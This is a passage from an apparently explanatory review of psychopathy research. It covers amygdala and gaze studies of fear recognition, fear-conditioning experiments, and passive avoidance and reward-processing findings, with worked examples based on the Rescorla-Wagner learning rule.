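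Contrary to the team's prediction, the amygdala's response was unrelated to callous-unemotional traits. This is a problem for Blair's theory, which he built to explain callousness rather than bad behaviour in general. However, the analysis had little chance of detecting a relationship, because it compared studies' average trait scores, and in the studies of fearful faces these all lay between 68% and 74% of the maximum. An earlier meta-analysis that Berluti and colleagues cite did find a weaker amygdala response in callous-unemotional youths.

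In *Brain Responses During Face Processing in Conduct Disorder*, De Brito, Rogers and colleagues (2025) took the better approach of comparing individuals within one large study. They scanned 161 young people with conduct disorder and 241 without, including many girls, whom most earlier studies had left out. The amygdala responded less in those with conduct disorder, and the subgroup with callous-unemotional traits seemed to account for the difference.

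In the subgroup low in callous-unemotional traits, boys had a stronger amygdala response than typical boys, while girls had a weaker one than typical girls. The results for boys fit Blair's view that callous children underreact and other badly behaved children often overreact, but the results for girls do not. The weaker response in conduct disorder was to faces in general, including neutral and angry ones, so it may reflect less interest in faces rather than a specific insensitivity to fear.

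Far fewer studies have scanned people while they watched others in pain. Berluti and colleagues found only three suitable studies, with 59 young people who had conduct problems. These participants had weaker responses in several regions, and the difference in the right temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, remained significant after strict statistical correction. The team did not find the differences it had expected in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are central to the brain's response to pain.

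### Looking at the eyes

People recognise a frightened face largely by its wide eyes, so Mark Dadds and colleagues tested whether callous-unemotional children miss fear because they look elsewhere. *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?* reports that when the researchers told children to look at the eyes, callous-unemotional traits were no longer associated with poor recognition. The deficit returned when the children were told to look at the mouth. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* also describes the children's recognition of fear as normal when they attended to the eyes.

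These children could evidently interpret a fearful expression once they had looked at the eyes. Some of the signal is therefore lost early, when most people would look at another person's eyes without being told to.

Suppose the boy in the toy case has a sensitivity of 0.8, so that the girl's crying subtracts 1.6 from what he gains by taking the toy when he looks at her face, and nothing when he doesn't. If he looks only half the time, it subtracts 0.8 on average. The toy is worth 1, so on average he still gains by taking it, although her crying bothers him a good deal whenever he notices it. An observer who saw only his behaviour would conclude that he was insensitive.

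A well-known patient with amygdala damage, SM, behaved in much the same way, so a problem with attention does not imply that the amygdala is healthy. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* recounts how she failed to look at the eyes in photographs of faces, and how her performance became normal when experimenters told her to look there. The amygdala may help direct the gaze to the eyes. Dadds's finding is therefore compatible with Blair's suspicion of the amygdala, though it suggests a different fault from the one Blair emphasised, which was a failure to link an act with distress that the child had already noticed.

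The gaze findings are also less consistent than the reversal between eyes and mouth suggests. Tkalcec, Baldassarri and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze behavior, facial emotion processing, and neural underpinnings*, tracked the gaze of 105 adolescents in a scanner while they judged the sex of faces. Thirty-nine had conduct disorder, 27 had autism and 39 had neither. Within the conduct-disorder group, those with higher callous-unemotional traits tended to look less at the eyes, but the trend was weak. The team found no difference between the conduct-disorder group and typical adolescents in the scans of the amygdala or the other regions it examined.

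Directing attention to the eyes does not always restore the brain's response either. *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits* cites an experiment in which a blue dot flashed on parts of a fearful face. Even when the dot flashed near the eyes, it failed to activate the amygdala in antisocial young people with high callous traits. A flashing dot may be a weaker prompt than an instruction, or the children Dadds studied may have learned to name the expression correctly while their emotional reaction to it stayed weak. Recognition scores cannot show whether a child who correctly identifies a frightened face is also troubled by it.

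### Spontaneous and deliberate responses

*Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* (Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata, 2025) distinguishes tasks that ask people to classify emotions from tasks that record their spontaneous reactions. The review links problems with sharing another person's emotion mainly to Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits, and problems with working out what another person feels more often to Factor 2 and antisocial personality disorder. This may be one reason tests of emotion recognition give such uneven results, since they mostly measure the ability to work out what others feel, which callousness affects less.

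Harma Meffert and colleagues compared spontaneous and deliberate responses in 2013. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 comparison participants while they watched videos of two hands touching, some affectionately and some painfully. To identify the brain regions involved in feeling such touches, the researchers also scanned the participants while they experienced similar ones themselves. When participants simply watched the videos, these regions were less active in the offenders with psychopathy. The researchers then told everyone to try to feel with the people in the videos, and the difference shrank markedly.

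The difference between the groups did not clearly disappear, and a modest remaining difference would be hard to detect in groups this small. Still, the offenders showed at least some of this brain response when asked to, so they were not completely incapable of it.

Lindsay Drayton and colleagues (2018) found a similar contrast in a task that involved no emotion. They showed 106 male offenders pictures of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes the figure could see fewer dots than the participant. People are usually slower to report how many dots they themselves see when the figure sees a different number, which suggests that they work out the figure's view without meaning to. Offenders with high psychopathy scores slowed down less. When they had to report how many dots the figure saw, their own view interfered about as much as it did for other offenders, so they seemed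 able to take the figure's perspective on purpose.

The size of the automatic effect also correlated with how many assault charges the men had, which links a rather artificial task to conduct outside the laboratory. Psychologists disagree about what the slowing means, because an arrow in place of the figure can produce a similar effect. The offenders may have been less distracted by where the figure was pointing, rather than less inclined to consider its point of view. That interpretation is closer to Newman's response modulation theory, which concerns attention in general.

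Instructions to imagine another person's pain do not always produce a typical brain response. Decety and colleagues (2013) showed 121 male prisoners pictures of painful injuries and asked them to imagine the injuries happening either to themselves or to someone else. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores had a fairly typical brain response when they imagined their own pain, but an atypical one when they imagined another person's. Meffert's participants watched moving hands and had just felt similar touches, which may have made it easier to imagine the other person's sensations.

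Drug studies also suggest that some responses are weak rather than missing. Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues describe an experiment on violent men with antisocial personality disorder. In those who also had psychopathy, the mid-cingulate cortex, a region involved in processing fear, responded less to fearful faces. A nasal dose of the hormone oxytocin counteracted this. In children with conduct problems, however, a smaller dose did not change the amygdala's response to fear.

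Meffert's experiment makes it hard to maintain that people with psychopathy lack the capacity to respond to another person's pain. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that they respond less unless something makes them attend to the pain. Blair's account of development needs little more than this weaker claim. A child who grabs a toy is not usually told to imagine how the other child feels, so if he responds to distress only when asked to, he would rarely learn from it.

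A normal response on request also doesn't show that the person cares. In the scanner, the offenders had a reason to cooperate and nothing to gain by ignoring the pain. A con man may imagine a victim's feelings to exploit them. Experimenters would have to test whether directed attention makes people with psychopathy less willing to cause distress later, when nobody is directing their attention, to find out whether it restores what Blair thinks is missing.

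## Fear conditioning and the anticipation of harm

A person who reacts weakly to a crying child may have trouble only with other people's feelings, or may be poor at anticipating anything unpleasant. Experiments with electric shocks help separate these possibilities because only the participant gets hurt. Weak anticipation of shocks would favour Blair's integrated emotion systems model over his earlier violence inhibition mechanism.

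### Lykken's buzzer and maze

The American psychologist David Lykken ran the best-known early experiment on fear conditioning in psychopathy for his doctoral thesis and published it in 1957. The PCL-R did not yet exist, so he used Cleckley's description to pick out young offenders with psychopathy and compared them with people who did not fit it. He sounded a buzzer, followed it with a shock and recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweating. The offenders with psychopathy sweated less than the comparison group when the buzzer sounded before a shock.

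Lykken also built a "mental maze" from pinball-machine parts. The psychologist Don Fowles describes it in *SPR Award, 1998*, the Society for Psychophysiological Research's tribute to Lykken. At each of 20 steps, participants chose between four options. One led to the next step, and the other three were errors, one of which gave a shock. Someone who ignored the shocks would spread their errors evenly, so about a third of their errors would bring a shock. The participants with psychopathy learned the correct route as quickly as the others, but they were worse at avoiding the errors that brought shocks.

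Lykken explained both results with what became known as the low-fear theory. He proposed that people with psychopathy are born less fearful than others, so they develop too little anxiety about punishment to outweigh the attraction of a reward. Blair's theory instead concerns how a child reacts to what happens to his victim.

Some evidence suggests that low fear appears early in life. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* cites a study in which 28-year-olds with high scores on a psychopathy questionnaire had been less fearful and more disinhibited than others at age three. Lykken did not think that low fear explained all antisocial behaviour. In a 1995 book he distinguished psychopaths from "sociopaths", whose crimes he blamed mainly on poor parenting.

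He also thought existing anxiety questionnaires measured the wrong thing, because they asked about general distress. A person can be tense and unhappy much of the time and still not avoid danger. He wrote his own questionnaire, which emphasised how anxiety affects behaviour, and its scores were more closely related to poor conditioning than those of a standard questionnaire.

One early result fits the low-fear theory less well. In 1970, Schmauk recorded skin conductance during a version of Lykken's maze with several kinds of punishment. As Arnett and Smith (1992) describe it, people with primary psychopathy sweated less than controls before pressing a lever that might bring a shock or the word "wrong" from the experimenter. When the punishment was a loss, they did not differ from controls. Someone born with too little fear should anticipate every kind of punishment weakly. The theory can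 accommodate Schmauk's result only if some punishments also matter more to these people than others.

### Waiting for a shock

Participants in Robert Hare's countdown task did not have to learn when a shock would come, because he told them exactly when to expect it. In one version from the 1960s, Hare warned 20 people to expect a shock at the number 8, then showed them the numbers 1 to 12 in order. He had divided them into two groups of ten by their scores on a questionnaire scale for psychopathic tendencies. As the 8 approached, skin conductance rose in both groups, but in the high scorers it rose later, more slowly and by less.

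A low learning rate (the α of the Rescorla-Wagner rule) cannot explain this result, because Hare's participants had nothing to learn, though it could explain why someone is slow to react to Lykken's buzzer. The high scorers knew as well as the low scorers that the shock was coming. Either the shock mattered less to them, or knowing it was coming had less effect on their bodies.

Hare proposed that people with psychopathy have an unusually steep gradient of fear, so their fear drops off quickly as a threat becomes more distant in time. As an invented example, suppose two people are equally afraid when the number 8 appears. With each number further from 8, the first person's fear is a fifth lower and the second person's is lower by half. At number 4, the first person has 41% of the final fear and the second has 6%. A prison sentence months away would hardly trouble the second person. However,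 Hare found that the high scorers' reaction was small as well as late, and a steep gradient alone would explain only the lateness.

Verona, Patrick and colleagues (2004) cite studies going back to Lykken's and describe them as consistently showing weak skin conductance before a shock or loud noise. But Arnett and Smith note that researchers have also reported a faster heartbeat in response to cues for punishment, which a simple absence of fear does not easily explain. In 1990 James Ogloff and Stephen Wong interpreted the combination as a sign of coping, since a person who braces for a shock may feel it less. Lykken studied this ability to reduce the impact of a predictable shock, which he called preception, and people with psychopathy seem to be good at it. If so, their weak skin conductance before a shock may partly reflect effective preparation.

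The startle reflex gives more specific evidence of a weak reaction to threat. In 1993 Christopher Patrick and colleagues reported that unpleasant pictures did not strengthen the startle blink in offenders with psychopathy. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* describes this as a consistent finding in offenders with very high scores on Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits. These offenders do blink at a sudden noise, so they are not simply sluggish. Later researchers found that the result depends on how familiar and complex the pictures are, which would be unexpected if the offenders had a fixed inability to react to threat.

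Another possibility is that the shock itself hurts people with psychopathy less. People in the general population who score high on psychopathy tolerate more pain, and Hare found that prisoners with psychopathic features sweated less when they received an injection. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a less painful shock corresponds to a lower λ. Modern experimenters try to control for this by adjusting the shock until every participant rates it the same.

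### A modern experiment, trial by trial

Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013), in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy as a function of interpersonal and affective disturbances*, tested 14 violent or sexual offenders held in two German high-security psychiatric institutions. Their PCL-R scores ranged from 25 to 34, and nine of them scored 30 or more. Before the experiment, each man chose a shock that he rated 8 out of 10 for unpleasantness. Each trial then went as follows:

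1. A grey photograph of a man's face appears. There are two such faces, both with neutral expressions.
2. Between one and four seconds after the face appears, the equipment records the participant's skin conductance. No shock has come yet, so any sweating reflects anticipation.
3. After four seconds, if the face is the one that predicts shock, the participant receives a half-second shock to the thumb on half of the trials. The other face never comes with a shock.
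4. The face disappears after five seconds, and the participant waits roughly ten seconds for the next one.

The men saw each face 32 times during this phase and were not told beforehand which one was paired with the shock. The researchers subtracted each man's sweat response to the safe face from his response to the shock face, so someone who sweated equally at both would score zero. At intervals they also asked each man how pleasant and how arousing he found each face, and how likely a shock was to follow it.

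On average, the men did not sweat more at the shock face than at the safe one, nor did they rate it as more unpleasant. But when the researchers asked how likely a shock was, the men clearly distinguished the two faces, so they had learned which one predicted it.

Other experiments show the same dissociation. Birbaumer, Veit and colleagues (2005), in *Deficient Fear Conditioning in Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of ten men with psychopathy, all on bail or parole, and ten healthy men from the community. In the healthy men, the cue that predicted the unpleasant event increased activity in the amygdala, orbitofrontal cortex, insula and anterior cingulate. The men with psychopathy showed no significant activity in this circuit. They did not sweat more at the cue or rate it as more unpleasant, although they judged normally how likely the unpleasant event was to follow. Rothemund and colleagues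 (2012) compared 11 criminals with psychopathy and 11 healthy controls, using faces and painful shocks. The criminals did not sweat or startle more at the face paired with shocks, and the researchers found no sign that poor reasoning explained this.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes expectation with a single number, V, so it cannot represent a dissociation between what people say they expect and how their bodies respond. A person who says that a shock is likely but does not sweat seems to have a high V for verbal report and a low V for sweating. This dissociation would explain why Cleckley's patients could state the penalty for theft and go on stealing.

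However, the two measures are not equally sensitive. After dozens of trials, participants can easily say which face comes with shocks, whereas skin conductance varies for many reasons. In a group of ten or so people, a real but modest increase in anticipatory sweating could easily go undetected even if their answers were nearly perfect. The experiments are also not fully independent. Birbaumer worked on both the 2005 and 2013 experiments, and some of Rothemund's co-authors had worked with him on an earlier one.

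Veit and colleagues had no comparison group. They argued that the task must work because healthy people in earlier experiments had learned to fear the same faces, but one of those experiments used 50% more trials. They were mainly interested in how the men differed from one another. In the first half of the learning phase, men with higher scores on the affective facet of the PCL-R, which covers traits such as shallow emotion and lack of remorse, showed less anticipatory sweating (r = −0.66). This relationship disappeared in the second half.

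The correlation with the affective facet is consistent with Blair's theory, but the evidence for it is weak. Equipment problems left usable sweat recordings from only 11 men, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.9 to −0.1. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for the other facets. The paper also reports more than a hundred correlations with PCL-R scores, about six of which would be significant by chance.

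Men with high affective scores also rated the shock face as more unpleasant than the safe one, even though they sweated less in response to it. Veit and colleagues suggest that these men were either imitating a normal reaction or correctly judging what the face meant without feeling much about it.

### The Wisconsin experiment

In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016), Schultz, Balderston and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result. They scanned men from a medium-security prison in Wisconsin and analysed data from 19 with PCL-R scores of 30 or more and 31 with scores of 20 or less. They used an anxiety questionnaire to divide the men with psychopathy into ten with the primary, low-anxiety type and nine with the secondary, high-anxiety type.

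The cues were two abstract images. One always ended with a shock that the participant had rated as painful but tolerable, and the other never did. Each image appeared five times, for eight seconds each time. Throughout, participants moved a cursor along a scale from 0 to 100 to show how strongly they expected a shock.

The men learned the rule, as in the German experiments, but this time their bodies reacted as well. Skin conductance was higher for the shock image across the whole sample, with no overall difference between men with and without psychopathy. In the left amygdala, men with either type of psychopathy responded more strongly to the shock image than the other prisoners did, by about one standard deviation.

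| Experiment | People with psychopathy | Comparison group | More sweating at the shock cue? | Amygdala response in psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbaumer and colleagues | 10 | 10 men from the community | No | Not significant |
| Rothemund and colleagues | 11 | 11 healthy controls | No | Not measured |
| Veit and colleagues | 14 | None | No | Not measured |
| Schultz and colleagues | 19 | 31 prisoners | Yes, across the whole sample | Stronger than in the comparison group |

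Schultz and colleagues give several possible reasons why earlier studies found weak conditioning. Some studies counted people as psychopathic at scores below 30, some used a bad smell instead of a shock, and some compared offenders with poorly matched controls. None separated primary from secondary psychopathy. In the Wisconsin experiment, the primary group tended to sweat more at the shock image than the secondary group did, so Schultz and colleagues suggest that the earlier findings of low fear were due to secondary psychopathy. They propose that anxious men with psychopathy may be actively suppressing their fear. The dorsal anterior cingulate, which is linked to the expression of fear, responded more in the primary group, while a lower part of the cingulate that helps to inhibit fear responded more in the secondary group.

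This would reverse Lykken's theory, in which the calm, primary type was the fearless one. But the difference in sweating between the two types fell just short of significance, and with groups of ten and nine, only a very large difference would have been easy to detect.

A different weakness of the amygdala result is that the prisoners without psychopathy showed no significant amygdala response to the shock image, although most other regions involved in fear learning responded. The response in the men with psychopathy may therefore look "enhanced" mainly because the comparison group's response was unusually weak. Schultz and colleagues suggest that prisoners in general may have weak amygdala responses. If so, comparing offenders with healthy men from the community, as Birbaumer did, would exaggerate how much psychopathy contributes to weak responses.

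Their other explanations account for only some of the conflict, since Rothemund and Veit both used shocks and most of Veit's men met the stricter cut-off. Other differences in design could matter more. A shock followed Veit's cue half the time, but always followed the Wisconsin cue. With a learning rate of 0.3, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives an expectation of shock of 0.83 after five cues that all lead to shocks, but the expectation stays around 0.5 when only half do. The cursor also kept the Wisconsin prisoners thinking about the next shock. Experiments that shift attention towards or away from a threat suggest that attending to it can restore a normal reaction in people with psychopathy.

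The findings of Schultz and colleagues make it unlikely that people with psychopathy simply cannot acquire a fear. The findings do not settle whether such people acquire it as readily as others when the threat is less certain or their attention is on something else.

### Automatic reactions and felt fear

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "fear". In *Parsing Fear*, Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil (2016) distinguished automatically detecting and reacting to a threat from consciously feeling afraid. A hiker, for example, may jump back from a stick that looks like a snake before feeling any fear. Their meta-analysis found evidence that automatic reactions are weaker in psychopathy, but much less convincing evidence that felt fear is. They concluded that many researchers had used "fear" for both, and so had claimed a general fearlessness that their measurements could not establish.

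The automatic deficit appears real but modest. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) combined 12 studies of 1,112 male offenders. Factor 1 scores correlated −0.22 with bodily and brain responses to threat, so they account for about 5% of the variation in these responses between offenders. Neither Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour, nor the total PCL-R score was related to these responses.

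Kozhuharova and colleagues argue that this does not fit the low-fear theory, which attributes the whole syndrome to weak fear. A defender of the theory could reply that impulsive crime has many causes, so not all of it should be related to fear. But that reply defends only a narrower theory, in which low fear contributes to the callous and manipulative traits. The finding also suggests a problem with experiments that compare groups by total score, including the Wisconsin one, because they may mix people with quite different responses to threat.

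The meta-analysis provides more evidence on how people react to threats than on how they learn to fear them. Most of the studies used unpleasant pictures. Four used fear conditioning or a similar procedure, and in at least two of these the experimenters told participants in advance what to expect. Veit's study of 14 men was the only one of the four in which participants clearly had to discover the danger for themselves.

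Abigail Marsh, whose research on fearful faces appears in the previous section, thinks people with psychopathy also feel less fear. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013) describes a study in which adolescents recalled frightening events from their own lives. Those with psychopathic traits reported fewer bodily changes, such as tense muscles, than the others, although judges rated the events as equally frightening. They also said they felt fear less often and less intensely in daily life, and two said they had never felt it.

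Marsh also quotes Hare's interview with a bank robber who could not understand why a teller had vomited during a robbery. The robber supposed he would be afraid if somebody pointed a gun at him, but when Hare asked how he would feel, he talked about what he would do, such as handing over the money or trying to get away. His answers could mean that he feels little fear, or that he feels it but is bad at describing it.

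Other evidence offers some support for the second possibility, but it is mixed. In one experiment, 138 men gave a two-minute speech about their worst faults while researchers recorded their sweating and heart rate. Among those with high psychopathy scores, especially on the interpersonal and affective traits, reports of bodily reactions matched the recordings poorly. A later experiment linked a similar mismatch to impulsiveness instead, and a study of 64 prisoners found no relationship between psychopathic traits and the ability to sense one's own heartbeat.

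Questionnaires create a further difficulty. Several psychopathy scales include items such as being afraid of fewer things than most people, so high scorers on them will report low fear almost by definition. The PCL-R's items are less directly about fear, so it is a better starting point for testing whether psychopathy involves low fear.

### Do people with psychopathic traits enjoy fear?

Some researchers think that fear is different rather than weaker in people with psychopathic traits. According to the fear enjoyment hypothesis, these people experience some of the arousal from danger as pleasant excitement. This could explain why threats fail to deter them even when their bodies react.

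Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025), in *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, tested the idea online with 211 volunteers from the general population, 69% of them women. Participants saw frightening and pleasant pictures and had to "approach" or "avoid" each one as fast as they could. People are usually slower when they have to approach something unpleasant or avoid something pleasant, and here the delay averaged about 45 milliseconds.

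The researchers predicted that people with high scores on self-reported interpersonal and affective traits would be quicker to approach frightening pictures and slower to avoid them. High scorers were quicker to approach the pictures (r = −0.20 between the traits and response time) but not slower to avoid them. They also rated the pictures more positively (r = 0.37).

"Enjoyment" is a strong word for these results. The frightening pictures averaged 1.8 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), so a somewhat more positive rating could still be very negative. High scorers were also quicker to avoid the pleasant pictures and rated them less positively. Weak emotional reactions to both kinds of picture would produce the same results, and that explanation is closer to Blair's model. Schneider and colleagues reply that when they compared each person's easy and difficult responses,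 the traits predicted a smaller delay only for the frightening pictures. This favours their hypothesis, though the effect was small. The pictures also posed no danger, so enjoying them would not necessarily mean looking forward to real harm, such as an electric shock.

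## Persistence for reward and the attention account

In the fear-conditioning experiments, the shock came whatever the participant did. Outside the laboratory, punishment usually follows something the person chose to do, often something rewarding. A shoplifter may succeed many times before a guard stops him. If he keeps stealing after his first arrest, he may care too little about the penalty, he may want the goods unusually badly, or he may not think about the penalty while he is in the shop.

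### Learning which numbers to leave alone

In *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) compared 19 people with psychopathy and 21 without on a game. Eight numbers appeared on a screen, one at a time, and participants decided whether to press a key. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Not pressing left the score unchanged. Each number came up ten times, and participants had to learn by trial and error which ones to avoid.

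Pressing for a losing number is a passive avoidance error, and failing to press for a winning number is an omission error. The participants with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than the comparison group. The size of the penalty made little difference to them, whereas the comparison group made fewer errors on numbers with larger penalties. Both groups made fewer omission errors on numbers with larger rewards, and the participants with psychopathy made about as many omission errors as the comparison group. They had therefore learned something about the numbers and were not just pressing for everything.

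An invented example shows why the effect of penalty size matters. Suppose a participant presses once for a losing number, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3 updates its expected value V, measured in thousands of points. Suppose also that the chance of pressing next time is

1 / (1 + e^(−5V)),

which is 50% when V is 0 and falls as V becomes more negative. The table compares someone who feels the whole loss with someone on whom it makes a fifth of the usual impression:

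| Points lost | Chance of pressing again, full sensitivity | Chance of pressing again, one-fifth sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 700 | 26% | 45% |
| 1,400 | 11% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 35% |

The less sensitive person makes more errors, and the errors depend much less on the penalty, which is roughly what Blair and colleagues found. But someone with full sensitivity and a learning rate of 0.06 would produce the same right-hand column, because only the product of sensitivity and learning rate matters after a single loss.

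The normal response to reward fits poorly with Blair's own theory, which predicts trouble with reward as well as punishment. Blair and Morton (2006) describe the evidence for impaired learning as less clear for reward than for punishment. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, people with psychopathy made poor choices based on both reward and punishment information. Participants had to compare two options, which may have been a harder test of reward learning than deciding whether to press for a single number. With about 20 people in each group, the 2004 experiment could also have missed a moderate problem with reward.

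Psychopathy is associated with only slightly worse performance on tests of holding back a movement, such as the test of pressing for every letter except X. *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, a meta-analysis of these tests, found a correlation of −0.14 between psychopathy and performance (95% confidence interval −0.25 to −0.03) in its main estimate, which combines 17 studies with 1,394 participants. That accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. A general difficulty with stopping might add a few errors in Blair's game, but it would not explain why a penalty of 2,000 points deterred people with psychopathy little more than a penalty of 1.

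### When winning competes with not losing

Blair's game mixed losing numbers with winning ones, so participants were trying to win points and avoid losses at the same time. Joseph Newman and David Kosson had already tested whether having both goals matters. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), they gave 60 male prisoners a similar task with small sums of money. In one version, the prisoners could win money by responding correctly and lose it by responding wrongly. In the other, they could only lose money, either by responding when they should not or by failing to respond when they should.

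Prisoners with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than the other prisoners in the version with both gains and losses, but did as well as them when the only aim was to avoid losing money. If losing money meant less to them in general, they should have done badly in both versions. However, the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate deficit in the losses-only version. Finding a significant group difference in one version but not in the other also does not establish that the deficit depends on the version.

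In 1987 Newman, Mark Patterson and Kosson published results from a card game that comes closer to the shoplifter's situation. A computer offers the player up to 100 cards, one at a time. Some cards win money and others lose it, and the player can stop whenever he likes. Nine of the first ten cards win, eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten. If each win gains one chip and each loss costs one, the sensible time to stop is around the middle:

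| Cards played | Wins among the last ten | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | +8 chips |
| 40 | 6 | +20 chips |
| 50 | 5 | +20 chips |
| 70 | 3 | +14 chips |
| 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −10 chips |

Prisoners with psychopathy played significantly more cards than other prisoners and lost more money. Psychologists call this reward-dominant responding, which means continuing to act for reward even after punishment has become frequent or severe.

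Slow learning would also make people play too long. In the game, the chance of winning falls by about one percentage point per card. A player who tracks it with the Rescorla-Wagner rule will lag by about 1/α cards, where α is his learning rate. He should therefore notice that the odds have turned against him about three cards late if α is 0.3 and ten cards late if it is 0.1. Ten extra cards would lose him only about one chip on average, but if α were 0.02 he would play to the end.

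Newman and colleagues varied the feedback to find out what would make players stop. Some players saw only the result of each card, others also saw a running display of their results, and a third group saw the display and had to wait five seconds before playing another card. The difference between prisoners with and without psychopathy disappeared in the third group.

The researchers added the wait because of earlier evidence that people who pause less after a loss learn less from punishment. Most people slow down after losing, but disinhibited people, including those with psychopathy, are less likely to. A forced pause gives players time to notice that the last few cards have lost. It does not make losing more unpleasant, so its success is hard to explain if prisoners with psychopathy kept playing because they did not mind losing. A fixed low learning rate cannot explain it either, unless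 the time spent on an outcome affects how much a person learns from it.

The prisoners who waited also saw the running display, so the pause may work only in combination with it. But Corr and Thompson (2014) found that a pause alone changed how ordinary volunteers played. Without the pause, people who described themselves on a questionnaire as strongly drawn to rewards played more cards and lost more money. With a five-second pause after each result, questionnaire scores no longer predicted how people played. The study examined reward-seeking in the general population, so it supports the explanation of the game better than it supports any claim about psychopathy.

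### Is the pull of reward unusually strong?

People high in psychopathy might also play too many cards because winning excites them more than it excites others. Researchers have tested this by measuring how strongly the brain responds to rewards and drugs.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine reward system hypersensitivity in individuals with psychopathic traits* (2010), Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues gave volunteers amphetamine, which makes brain cells release dopamine. They measured the release with positron emission tomography (PET), using a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Released dopamine displaces the tracer, so a larger drop in the signal means more dopamine was released. They focused on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the lower (ventral) striatum that responds strongly to rewards.

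The 30 volunteers had filled in a questionnaire whose two main scales measured impulsive-antisocial traits and fearless dominance, a mixture of social confidence and low fear. People with higher impulsive-antisocial scores released considerably more dopamine. Fearless dominance was unrelated to dopamine release, and a direct comparison confirmed that the two correlations differed.

Neither scale measures callousness well, so the experiment does not establish whether callous people respond strongly to reward. Health Imaging described the participants, 15 men and 15 women, as normal individuals, so most would have much milder traits than prisoners with psychopathy. With only 30 participants, the size of the correlation is also uncertain. Still, the result helps explain the high rate of drug problems among people who score high on Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial part of the PCL-R.

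Most experiments on adolescents use the monetary incentive delay task. A shape signals whether the participant could win money on the next trial, could lose it, or neither. After a few seconds a target flashes up, and the participant has to press a button quickly enough to win the money or avoid the loss. Researchers measure brain activity during the wait and again when the result appears.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Externalizing Tendencies on Neural Responsivity*, used this task with 29 healthy adolescents from Brooklyn. Those with more callous-unemotional traits showed more activity in the ventral striatum while waiting for a possible reward. But callous adolescents also tend to be aggressive and break rules, and the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for this behaviour. Aggression and rule-breaking,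 rather than callousness, also predicted a weaker amygdala response to losing money. The sample was too small to separate these closely related traits confidently, but the results fit those of Buckholtz and colleagues.

Other studies have produced conflicting results. Huang and colleagues cite one in which the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to winning in adolescents with behavioural disorders, and another in which the ventral striatum responded less in those whose problems had begun early and lasted. A study of boys aged 8 to 11 found no relationship between callous-unemotional traits and responses to winning. Dugré and Potvin (2023), in *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits*, report a similar disagreement in adults. They suggest that researchers may be mixing different kinds of callous children. In a study they cite, callous-unemotional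 traits were associated with weak bodily responses to reward in children from stable homes, but with strong responses in those whose families faced a lot of hardship. Averaging the two groups could easily produce no difference, or a difference in either direction.

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study has a much larger sample of more than 11,000 American children, who were about nine and a half on average when they did the incentive task. Hawes and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Processing in Children With Disruptive Behavior Disorders and Callous-Unemotional Traits*, compared typical children with children who had behavioural disorders, with or without callous-unemotional traits. When they received a reward, the children with both behavioural disorders and callous-unemotional traits had stronger responses across the brain's reward network than typical children. The children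 with behavioural disorders alone had weaker responses than either of the other groups while they were waiting for a reward.

This may not be evidence that callous children in particular find rewards more exciting. In Dugré and Potvin's study of 995 children with behavioural disorders, both the callous and the non-callous groups responded more strongly than typical children in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex when a reward arrived. The stronger response in those two regions was therefore associated with bad behaviour, whether or not the child was callous.

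*Neural response to monetary loss among youth with disruptive behavior disorders* (Byrd, Hawes and colleagues, 2021) found comparable activity across the same kinds of groups, both while children waited for a possible loss and when they lost. In a sample of this size, the null finding is fairly good evidence that badly behaved children, callous or not, register a small loss much as other children do. But the experimenters tell participants in the incentive task what every shape means, so nobody has to learn from the losses. Children could respond to them normally and still fail to change their behaviour afterwards. Byrd and colleagues call for more precise study of other aspects of punishment sensitivity.

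People with high psychopathic traits may respond strongly to losses as well as rewards. In a trust game reported by PsyPost, they showed stronger electrical brain responses than others both when a partner treated them fairly and when a partner betrayed them. Their response to betrayal suggests that they are not indifferent to unexpected losses.

The evidence for an unusually strong response to reward is better for impulsive and antisocial traits than for callous ones. Such a response might help explain why some people with psychopathy gamble, take drugs and steal on impulse, but these problems are also common among offenders without psychopathy. It explains much less about why they are indifferent to the people they hurt.

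### Response modulation

Newman's explanation began in 1980, when he and Ethan Gorenstein, both then graduate students, pointed out similarities between psychopathy and the behaviour of rats with damage to the frontal cortex or the septum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Punishment is less effective at stopping these rats from doing something that used to bring a reward. They also struggle to hold back when they can get food only by waiting.

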